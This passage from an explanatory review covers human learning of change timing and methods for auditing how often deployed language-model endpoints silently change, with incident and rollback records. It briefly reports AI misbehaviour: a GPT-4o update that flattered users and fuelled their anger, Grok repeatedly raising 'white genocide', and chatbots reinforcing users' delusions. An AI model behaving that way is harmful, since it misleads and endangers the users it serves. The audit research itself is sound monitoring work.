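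Everyone in a group saw the same sequence of reversals. Marković and colleagues had generated 100,000 candidate sequences for each kind of timing and kept the one in which a simulated player with the right belief about timing had the largest advantage over a player with the wrong one. This made differences in belief easier to detect, but the sequences were also unusually favourable to people who had learned the timing, and a typical sequence might reveal fewer such people.

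### Do the two teams disagree?

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues found that people adapt to the timing of changes, while Marković and colleagues found clear signs of this in only about a quarter of people. The two results are compatible, because a group's behaviour can shift with that timing even if only some of its members adapt.

The measures also differ. Marković and colleagues classified each person from choices between two cards, or three options at most, and even the better card lost a fifth of the time. Someone might roughly sense that a reversal is due but seldom act on it in a way the model can distinguish from an ordinary response to a loss. The 11 of 41 is therefore better read as a count of the people whose choices clearly showed sensitivity to timing than of everyone who had learned something about it.

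Equal scores in the two groups do not contradict Prat-Carrabin and colleagues' finding either, which concerns how people draw conclusions from data. People can change how they do this without becoming much more accurate, especially if they adapt only partly.

A constant hazard rate may describe most people's choices well even when changes are regular, because most people had not clearly learned the regularity after hundreds of trials. A constant hazard rate that fits human observers is therefore weak evidence that changes come at random in the experiment or, by extension, in a deployed system.

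Razmi and Nassar (2024) write in *Optimal Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* that we don't yet know how people and animals learn the structure of a changing environment. They propose a Bayesian learner that is not given the kind of change in advance. It estimates the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state, partly by counting past moves, and always assigns some probability to a new state. In simulations, it handled four kinds of sequence: lasting jumps, single outliers, reversals between known states, and states that follow one another in a fixed order.

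Razmi and Nassar's learner learned to raise its learning rate after a lasting jump but not after an outlier, as people do in experiments where they face one or the other. A detector built only for jumps would have to treat an outlier as two changes in quick succession. But the learner is a hidden Markov model, so its chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the state has lasted. It could represent regular gaps between changes only by splitting a state into several phases, as the 2022 model of Marković and colleagues does.

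### Abrupt jumps and gradual drift

All these experiments use sources that switch suddenly. A source can also follow a *random walk*, in which its average moves by a small random amount at every step. A hazard rate is of little use here, because the average is always changing and only the size of each change is uncertain.

An observer who expects jumps should nearly ignore small errors, which are probably noise, and move almost all the way to the new observation after a very large one. In a random walk, by contrast, old data lose their value gradually, and the best learning rate barely depends on the size of the error. For example, if each random step has the same standard deviation as the noise, the best learning rate settles at 0.62 for errors of any size.

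Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025), in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, directly compared learning under sudden and gradual changes in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants tried to catch beams from a star by placing a paddle on a ring around it and choosing the paddle's width. A catch earned ten points with a narrow paddle and five with a wide one, and a miss lost ten points with either. The average direction of the beams jumped at unpredictable moments in one experiment and followed a random walk in the other. In both, the spread of the beams also switched between low and high.

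People responded to the same error differently in the two experiments. Their learning rate rose sharply after large errors when the direction jumped, but they gave small and large errors more equal weight when it drifted. Both patterns matched a Bayesian observer that assumed the correct kind of change. Participants caught 81% of the beams in the first experiment and 77% in the second.

People could also tell a change in spread from a change in direction, which is difficult because both produce larger errors at first. They changed the paddle's width for a sustained period only after the spread had changed. Someone watching an AI system's quality scores faces a similar problem when the scores become more erratic without getting worse on average, though the experiment did not test this.

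The most serious objection from eLife's peer reviewers concerns trials on which people left the paddle where it was. After the smallest errors, people moved it on only about 20% of trials in the jumping environment and about 40% in the drifting one. A trial without movement counts as a learning rate of zero, so it lowers the average for small errors. Suppose a person moves the paddle on 20% of trials after small errors and 90% after large ones, and always goes 60% of the way to the new observation when they move it. Their average learning rate would rise from 0.12 after small errors to 0.54 after large ones, even though they went the same fraction of the way each time they moved.

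One reviewer therefore asked for a comparison with a simple delta rule that has a fixed learning rate and the same reluctance to move. The Bayesian models in the study included this reluctance, but without the comparison we can't easily tell how much of the rise in learning rate comes from inference about jumps. The reviewer also noted that, on trials where people moved the paddle, their learning rate rose much less steeply with the size of the error.

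Reviewers also objected that the study had not fitted the models to individual participants. About 10% of people in the drifting environment better matched the model that expects jumps, and others may have mixed the two approaches. Foucault and colleagues agreed to fit the models to individuals, test the simple delta rule and examine mixtures. The journal judged the evidence solid for most of their conclusions but incomplete for some.

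Before starting, participants heard about the forces that would shift the star's direction, and they took a quiz to check that they had understood. The experiment is good evidence that people can respond in a way that suits the kind of change, but because of these instructions, it doesn't show that they would discover the kind of change from data alone.

An older paper, *Learning in a changing environment*, gives some reason for doubt. It reports three experiments in which people learned to predict outcomes from several cues. The participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes in the relation between cues and outcomes, but there was no evidence that they adapted to the two in qualitatively different ways. The tasks differ enough to explain the disagreement. When a prediction depends on several cues, people can't tell from one large error which relation has changed, so a jump is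 harder to recognise than when a beam suddenly arrives from the opposite side of a ring.

### Smooth changes reported in steps

People may also respond to a gradual change as if it were a series of jumps. In *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, Ricci and Gallistel (2017) had nine people each draw red and green rings from a virtual box 10,000 times and use a slider to estimate the proportion of green rings. They told participants that the proportion would change, but not how. For four people, it rose and fell smoothly, repeating every 200 draws. For the other five, it stayed constant for long stretches and then moved gradually to a new value.

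All nine people held the slider still for many draws and then moved it, although the proportion never jumped. One person left it alone for 711 draws. In the group with constant stretches, people adjusted the slider only slightly more often while the proportion was changing, waiting an average of 27 draws between adjustments compared with 30 during the constant stretches. The four people who faced the wave moved the slider more than twice as often overall as that group, about 785 times each compared with 349.

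Ricci and Gallistel explain the steps with a model that keeps a record of past change points, such as 25% green from the start and 90% green from draw 41. The model keeps its current estimate until recent draws differ too much from it, then picks the most likely of three explanations. The estimate may have rested on too few draws, in which case the model recalculates it. The last change point may have been a mistake, in which case the model deletes it and pools the data on either side. Or a new change may have happened, in which case the model adds it to the record.

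In the earlier experiment by Gallistel and colleagues, where the proportion did jump, people sometimes reported a change and then withdrew the report after seeing more draws. The second explanation accounts for this, but delta rules cannot, because a delta rule keeps only its current estimate and has no record of a past change to revise. The Bayesian detector can revise its estimate of when the last change occurred, since more draws can move probability from a short run length back to a long one.

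Ricci and Gallistel used Adams and MacKay's Bayesian detector as their ideal observer. People who faced the wave estimated the true proportion with 50% more error than the others did, but the two groups' estimates were almost equally close to the detector's. This suggests that the wave caused people and the detector similar difficulties. The detector is not really ideal for this task, because it can only approximate a wave by short constant runs.

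Researchers disagree about whether the steps reveal how people perceive probability or only how they use a slider. Ricci and Gallistel argue that reluctance to make small adjustments can't be the cause, because the smallest adjustments were the most common in the earlier experiment. This does not answer Foucault and Meyniel's objection that adjustments of any size take time. Ricci and Gallistel's participants also knew that the proportion would change and had to move the slider separately from drawing a ring, conditions that favoured steps in *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024).

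Either way, participants' reports change in steps. Users of an AI system may behave similarly, though this is an inference from an experiment with nine people and a box of rings. If they do, the dates of their complaints could make a gradual decline look like one or more sudden changes. An auditor who estimated a hazard rate from those complaints would be counting how often users revised their opinions.

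The wave was also a test of whether people can learn timing without being told about it. The four people who saw it did better than the other five on a measure that depends on knowing the pattern of change, and Ricci and Gallistel conclude that people can detect a repeating cycle. In the last 1,000 draws the wave stopped and the proportion stayed at 50%. Two of the four soon held their estimates mostly constant, but the other two kept moving the slider widely. They may have expected the cycle to continue or been following chance runs of red and green, which are common when the proportion is 50%.

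## How often served models change

Experimenters set the hazard rate in a laboratory task, but outsiders have to estimate a deployed model's hazard rate from observation because providers disclose too little. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine large providers lets outsiders verify which version of a model is answering them. Only two publicly list the dated versions that their general model names currently refer to.

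Until recently, frequent checks cost too much. DailyBench ran five language models through a benchmark four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2022 that a third of the machine-learning services they tested had shifted significantly, but language models were not yet in wide use. Their 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions covered only two dates.

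### Hourly log probabilities from 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by requesting a single token in reply to the letter "x". Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because a server processes many users' requests together and successive requests may reach different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

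1. Collect $N$ responses from an earlier period and $N$ from a later one.
2. For each token that appears in any response, average its log probability in each period. If a response does not list the token, use the lowest value that the response does list.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all $n$ tokens.

The result is the test statistic

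$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test checks whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. It repeatedly splits all $2N$ responses at random into two groups of $N$ and recomputes $S$ each time. If nothing has changed, the real split into earlier and later responses is equivalent to a random split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the $S$ of the real split.

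To measure the method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which produces 58 altered versions of a model by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The score was the probability that $S$ is larger for a pair of samples with one from an altered model than for a pair with both from the original. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

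With 10 responses per sample, the log-probability method scored 0.915. A method based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compares the wording of longer replies scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies. The log-probability method reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights far less.

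Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months in 2025. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, so the average was about 83 days per endpoint, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. For every hour, they computed $S$ from two adjacent windows of 24 responses, in effect comparing one day with the next. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 values.

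This rule is much stricter than an ordinary permutation test because the endpoints supplied about 375,000 hours of data. Even a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each hourly test would produce roughly 375 false alarms.

An $S$ of 1.0 is a large shift. Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on one day, and −1.7, −0.6 and −3.9 on the next. The absolute differences are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so $S$ is 1.0. The first token's probability falls from about 61% to 18%, and the second token becomes the most likely reply.

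The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the number of changes to expect if every provider had the same rate.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Expected at a common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
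| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 37 |

The overall rate is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a hazard rate of about one in 10,000 per hour. If changes occur independently, a count of 37 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.2 changes a year, or one change per 7,000 to 14,000 hours. The interval accounts only for random variation in the count, not for changes that the rule missed or flags that were not real changes.

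### What the count leaves out

Nobody could check the 37 flags against a record of the providers' changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Chance alone would rarely push $S$ 12 standard deviations above its average, so most of the flags probably mark real changes. The number of missed changes is much harder to judge.

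The benchmark score of 0.915 does not help here, because it describes the method without a fixed alarm threshold. In the field, a small retraining that the permutation test would detect could easily leave $S$ below 1.0. A six-hour fault affects only a quarter of a 24-response window, so it has to be four times as large as a lasting change to produce the same $S$. Gradual drift can also go undetected, since each day looks much like the one before. A second change within a few days of the first is harder to flag because the first inflates the running standard deviation, so very short gaps between changes would look rarer than they are.

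A fault that affects few requests would be very hard to detect. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, an hourly check would encounter the fault about once every five days, and averaging it with the other responses would hide it. The method also cannot detect a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens replies at busy times.

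But some of the flagged changes may not matter to users. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. Two of the 37 changes also appear twice in the count, once on the free version of an endpoint and once on the paid version.

Whether a model has changed also depends on what the auditor measures. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers seven weeks apart under the same model name. The effect of option order had roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of reversing the verb in the question was −0.273 both times. Of these two effects, only option order would have given a monitor a change to detect. The hazard rate for refusals could therefore be well below the rate for log probabilities, even on the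 same endpoint.

The sample is also unusual. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned log probabilities. The ten providers in the table don't include Anthropic or Google, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. The hazard estimate therefore applies mainly to companies that host other developers' models.

Undercounting changes would only modestly affect a Bayesian detector. If the rule caught only one change in ten, the true hazard would be about one in 1,000 per hour, and that tenfold error would change the delay in the refusal example by less than an hour and a half.

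### Differences between providers

We can test whether all ten providers share one hazard rate with a chi-square test, which sums $(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2/\text{expected}$ over the providers' counts in the table. The sum is about 21 with 9 degrees of freedom. If the rates were equal, a sum at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. Fireworks contributes 8.4 of the 21, OpenAI 6.0 and Lambda 3.8.

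The 1% figure is rough because seven of the ten expected counts are below five, and the chi-square approximation works best when they are all at least five. The test also treats the changes as independent. If one software update changed several endpoints at the same provider, the evidence for different rates would be weaker than it looks.

OpenAI's record of no changes is still hard to reconcile with a common rate. With six changes expected, the probability of seeing none is about 1 in 400, though this is less surprising than it sounds because it comes from picking out the most extreme provider afterwards. OpenAI's true hazard rate could still be above zero, since a rate of up to about 0.43 changes a year, or one per 20,000 hours, would produce no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at least 5% of the time.

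OpenAI's endpoints may be stable partly because some serve dated versions. One of the monitored endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI is supposed to leave unchanged. The rule flagged a change on the GPT-4o endpoint of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which also hosts OpenAI's models. The hazard may therefore depend on the host and on whether the model name is dated, as well as on the developer.

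A monitor could use a separate hazard for each provider, but it would detect changes only slightly sooner. Fireworks' observed rate is about one change per 4,000 hours, five times the highest rate that fits OpenAI's record comfortably. That fivefold difference equals 1.6 nats of evidence, which takes about 100 answers, or one hour, to collect in the refusal example. The choice of hazard matters more for false alarms, which become roughly five times as frequent if a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold applies Fireworks' hazard to OpenAI.

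### Detecting changes without log probabilities

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the reply. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

A language model gives each possible token a score and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by $d$, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

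$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If the two tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.25%, and detecting the difference reliably would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. Without a tie, a low temperature hides the update. For example, if one token already leads by 1, the model picks it practically every time both before and after the update.

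The paper proves a general version of this result. For a small change to the model's parameters in direction $h$, the ease of detection depends on

$$\text{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\,\Sigma\,J\,h$$

where $J$ describes how the scores respond to the parameters and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sampled token. As $T$ approaches zero, $1/T^2$ grows without limit. If a single token leads, $\Sigma$ shrinks even faster and the product goes to zero. If two or more are tied, $\Sigma$ does not vanish, so for almost every direction of change the product grows without limit.

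Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between identical requests can change which token is chosen. To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those whose first output token varied. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, the method scored 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only replies scored 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

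The field study covered 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five border inputs on each. The researchers recorded 50 replies per prompt as a reference, then collected three more every 24 hours. They measured the distance between the new and reference replies as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

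Eight endpoints met this condition. The method misses brief changes by design, and it may miss some lasting ones. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and the model then starts returning only one of them, the distance is 0.5, right at the threshold.

One of the eight changes is publicly documented. According to Together AI's changelog, on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected to a newer version on January 23. The researchers suggest that those hosts may have made a similar swap.

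Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years come to 2.4 a year, nearly three times the rate from the log-probability study. The true ratio may be higher, because a change in the first or last four days could not have counted. Over the remaining 15 days alone, the rate is 3.7 a year. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, but the studies differ in their endpoints, dates and alarm rules, so the cause is unclear.

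### Chatbots and comparisons of two dates

People who use a chatbot through its own website may see changes more often, because the provider can also alter the system prompt, tools and routing. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. He found three changes in the services, some of them temporary. For example, when Mistral moved his account to a new interface, the chatbot's stated confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale and its comments became about three times as long or more.

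Two of the five configurations were settings of the same model, Claude Opus 5, and changed together. Counting them as one leaves four services, with a third of a year of observation in total.

| Study | Years of observation | Changes | Changes per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, border inputs | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 to 4.7 |
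| Vasilyev, chatbot judgments | 0.33 | 3 | 9 | 1.9 to 27 |

The rates and intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, assuming changes are independent. The rates range from about one change per 10,000 hours to one per 1,000. Vasilyev's figure is the least certain because it is based on three episodes in a single month, and he chose those episodes after looking at the data.

Ordinary variation can also look like a change. In a nine-day trial of *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that runs daily, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and fell behind other models again the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. Nine daily scores are too few to show whether the peak came from that alteration or from chance.

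In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared only two dates but found a much larger difference. They ran 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In early October 2025, they tested the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 opening prompts and compared the results with an existing benchmark that had used the same prompts in mid-August. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

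The endpoint for the older GPT-4o gave about the same results on both dates, so a difference in the testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. According to OpenAI, the name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it is expected to change. The comparison shows that at least one change came between August and October, but not how many or when. It therefore adds little to an estimate of the hazard rate, though it shows how large a change can be.

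### Too few changes to learn their timing

The average rate of changes is much easier to estimate than a pattern in their timing. In the card-game research by Marković and colleagues, a simulated learner needed more than 400 trials, or about 21 changes, to learn that changes came at regular intervals. At 0.86 changes a year, one endpoint would take about 24 years to change 21 times.

The comparison is loose, because that learner had to infer each change from noisy wins and losses. Suppose instead that an auditor knows the exact date of every change and has to decide whether the hazard is constant or the gaps are as regular as those in the card game. If the gaps are that regular, each one provides about 1.1 nats of evidence on average. Three gaps are enough for odds of more than 20 to 1, but observing that many would take three and a half years at the estimated rate.

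Weaker patterns take far longer to reach the same odds. The two-phase gaps described earlier, in which a provider builds an update and then tests it, each supply only 0.12 nats of evidence, so reaching those odds takes about 26 gaps, or 30 years.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 and tried to retest them a year later. By then, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

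A monitor therefore has to estimate the timing of changes by pooling data from many endpoints or take it from outside knowledge. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, 189 endpoints together produce 21 changes in about seven weeks. But measuring the gap between changes requires a change at both ends, so the 37 flagged changes on 29 endpoints give only eight complete gaps. None of the eight can be longer than the few months of tracking, although the average gap at the estimated rate is 14 months. The 160 endpoints without a flagged change show only that their gaps outlasted the tracking.

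Longer tracking would help. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the monitoring continues and that a website with live results is in preparation. Pooling also assumes that the endpoints share a pattern, which is doubtful across providers because their average rates seem to differ. Pooling within one provider is safer but slower. Fireworks' 14 endpoints would take about eight months to produce 21 changes at their observed rate, and it is unknown how long OpenAI's would take.

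## When changes come in deployment, and what form they take

Status pages contain many more dated events than audits of model changes do. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by August 31, 2024. An incident is an operational problem, such as errors or slow replies, and need not involve a model change. The reports are therefore direct evidence of when services fail, but only indirect evidence of when models change. Most exact dates of model changes come from a few accounts that providers published after something went wrong.

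### Uneven gaps between incidents

Under a constant hazard, the median gap between events is about 0.69 times the average gap. More regular gaps give a higher ratio, such as about 0.85 for the two-phase gaps described earlier. All eight services that Chu and colleagues studied have a lower ratio.

| Service | Average gap between incidents (days) | Median gap (days) | Median divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
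| OpenAI API | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| DALL·E | 18.2 | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI Playground | 39.9 | 16.8 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic API | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 4.8 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| Anthropic Console | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Character.AI | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.45 |

Chance can't explain the low ratios at the busiest services. For the OpenAI API, with 242 incidents, random variation would rarely move the ratio by more than 0.1. A constant hazard for each service would also produce fewer very short gaps. About 16% of OpenAI's gaps and 18% of Anthropic's would last less than a day, but the actual shares were 29% and 35%.

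One possible explanation is that incidents come in bursts, because one fault sets off another or a first repair fails. Another is that the hazard rate itself drifts, staying low for some months and high for others. There is good evidence of drift. The number of incidents in one week was correlated with the number up to 12 weeks earlier at OpenAI and up to seven weeks earlier at Anthropic, even though over 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours. ChatGPT's monthly incidents also tended to rise as its traffic grew. Short bursts may occur as well, but a constant hazard rate clearly does not fit service faults over years. Wilson and colleagues' hierarchical model, in which the hazard rate can jump, would fit them better.

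The end of an incident is also a change point. On average, ChatGPT's incidents began 4.0 days apart and took 3.6 hours to resolve. For a monitor of its error rate, the hazard would therefore be about 0.01 per hour during normal service and 0.27 per hour during a fault. A single hazard fitted to both would be twice the correct rate for normal service and 13 times too low for faults. Radillo and colleagues' method allows separate switching rates, which would avoid this problem.

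There is much less evidence about changes to the models themselves. Chauvin and colleagues flagged three changes on one Nebius endpoint between August and October 2025, although Nebius averaged 0.9 changes per endpoint per year. If all 36 Nebius endpoints had the same constant hazard, the chance that at least one would have three or more flagged changes is about 4%. This weakly suggests clustering, but that endpoint may just change more often than the others.

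### Weekdays, working hours and load

OpenAI and Anthropic had significantly more incidents on weekdays than at weekends. Character.AI had no such pattern, and Chu and colleagues suggest this may be because people use it mainly for leisure. Incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time.

Faults could follow working hours because engineers deploy changes then or because users send more requests. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It classifies 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves AI models. About 42% were timeouts or exhausted resources, which are often signs of heavy load. Only two were operational failures during a rollout, although about 28 others involved misconfigured headers or deployment templates, which may also have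 come from new deployments. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

The cause of a change affects whether a monitor should measure the hazard per request or per hour. If heavy traffic causes faults, the hazard per request may be steadier. If updates cause them, the hazard per hour is likely to be steadier, because doubled traffic doesn't by itself make a provider release updates more often.

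The working-hours peak may also partly reflect when staff notice faults. For outages, the delay in noticing is probably short. On April 10, 2024, user complaints about ChatGPT reached an abnormal level at around 17:30, and OpenAI began investigating at 17:56. Quality problems can take far longer to appear in the log. In its status-page report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had identified the root causes of that summer's faults, 38 days after the earliest one began.

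Some faults never reach a status page. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that only audits, complaints or manual review revealed them. The incidents range from invented legal citations to the British Post Office's accounting system, so 53% is not an estimate for language models, but the finding is another reason to treat incident logs as incomplete.

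Even a strong working-hours pattern would barely change the detection delay. If every change came within a 40-hour working week, the hazard during those hours would be 4.2 times the average. That increase is equivalent to 1.4 nats of evidence, or about 90 answers in the refusal example, which take less than an hour to collect. Setting the hazard to zero outside working hours would be a much larger mistake than ignoring the pattern, because the detector could then never place a change at night.

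### Does quality itself follow the clock?

A model's quality could also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They attribute about 20% of the variance in its average scores to interacting daily and weekly cycles, with a swing of 14% of the full scale. They suggest that providers cope with busy periods by using methods that need less computation, such as sending requests to compressed models. Anthropic says it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

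Chance could explain most of the variation that Tschisgale and Wulff found. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.082 even if the model never changed. The published strengths of the cycles and their 20% share of the variance imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083. Real cycles of that strength, added to the sampling noise, would have raised the standard deviation to about 0.09.

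Chauvin and colleagues monitored the same dated version during those months and flagged no change. That doesn't rule out a daily cycle, because they compared windows of 24 hourly responses, which would average it out. *GardenBench* reports daily scores from August 17 to 31, 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro varied most, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 stayed fairly close to their averages. Two weeks is too short to establish a weekly cycle.

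If deployment data contains regular cycles, they belong in the detector's model of the data rather than in its hazard rate. A dip that returns every weekday afternoon is normal behaviour, and a detector that treats each dip as a change will raise an alarm every weekday.

### Releases and published dates

Some changes, such as a model's announced retirement, have dates that users can know in advance. The hazard is close to one on the published date, however long the current run has lasted, so only a hazard that depends on the calendar can represent these changes. In the refusal example, raising the hazard a hundredfold on such a date would reduce the evidence needed to detect the change by 4.6 nats, or nearly three hours of data.

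Many updates have no published schedule. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. He was writing about a year after the May 2024 launch, so the updates came roughly every ten weeks on average. Determining whether the gaps were regular would require all five dates.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code in 2026 suggests that changes can cluster around a release. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release. On April 16, the day it released the model, it also added a system-prompt line that capped message length. It had already made two other harmful changes. On March 4, it lowered the default effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, and on March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. It reversed or fixed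 the three problems on April 7, 10 and 20.

These dates give six change points in 47 days, with gaps of 22, 12, 3, 6 and 4 days. The average gap in Chauvin and colleagues' audit is about 14 months. The two figures describe different things, since Anthropic states that the changes did not affect its API. Anthropic also published the dates only because users had complained, so a period without complaints would have produced no such account.

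Changes may also cluster at Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes two redirections there, six days apart.

This evidence isn't enough to estimate how much a release raises the hazard, but it does count against applying the two-phase hazard to everything a provider changes. The two-phase hazard is lowest just after an update, but a provider may soon have to repair what it has just released. A reasonable guess is a constant hazard that the monitor raises for a few weeks around each known release.

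### Rollbacks bring back old behaviour

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. On April 28, OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Returning to an earlier version breaks the Bayesian detector's assumption that every change brings new parameters.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had an even shorter episode. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone modified the system prompt Grok used on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" for a few hours that day. The table lists these two cases and six from Anthropic.

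| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, altered system prompt | May 14, 2025 | Same day | A few hours |
| ChatGPT, flattering GPT-4o update | April 25, 2025 | From April 28, 2025 | 3 to 4 days |
| Claude Code, cap on message length | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| Claude, stray foreign characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, compiler bug | August 26, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 9 days |
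| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |

The eight changes lasted about 13 days on average. All of them caused complaints, so they don't show what share of all changes providers reverse.

The possibility of a rollback makes the hazard fall with run length. Suppose that 20% of changes are mistakes, which the provider reverses with a hazard of 1/300 per hour, and that the other 80% last, with a hazard of 1/10,000 per hour. Just after a change, the overall hazard is

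$$0.2\times\frac{1}{300}+0.8\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}340}$$

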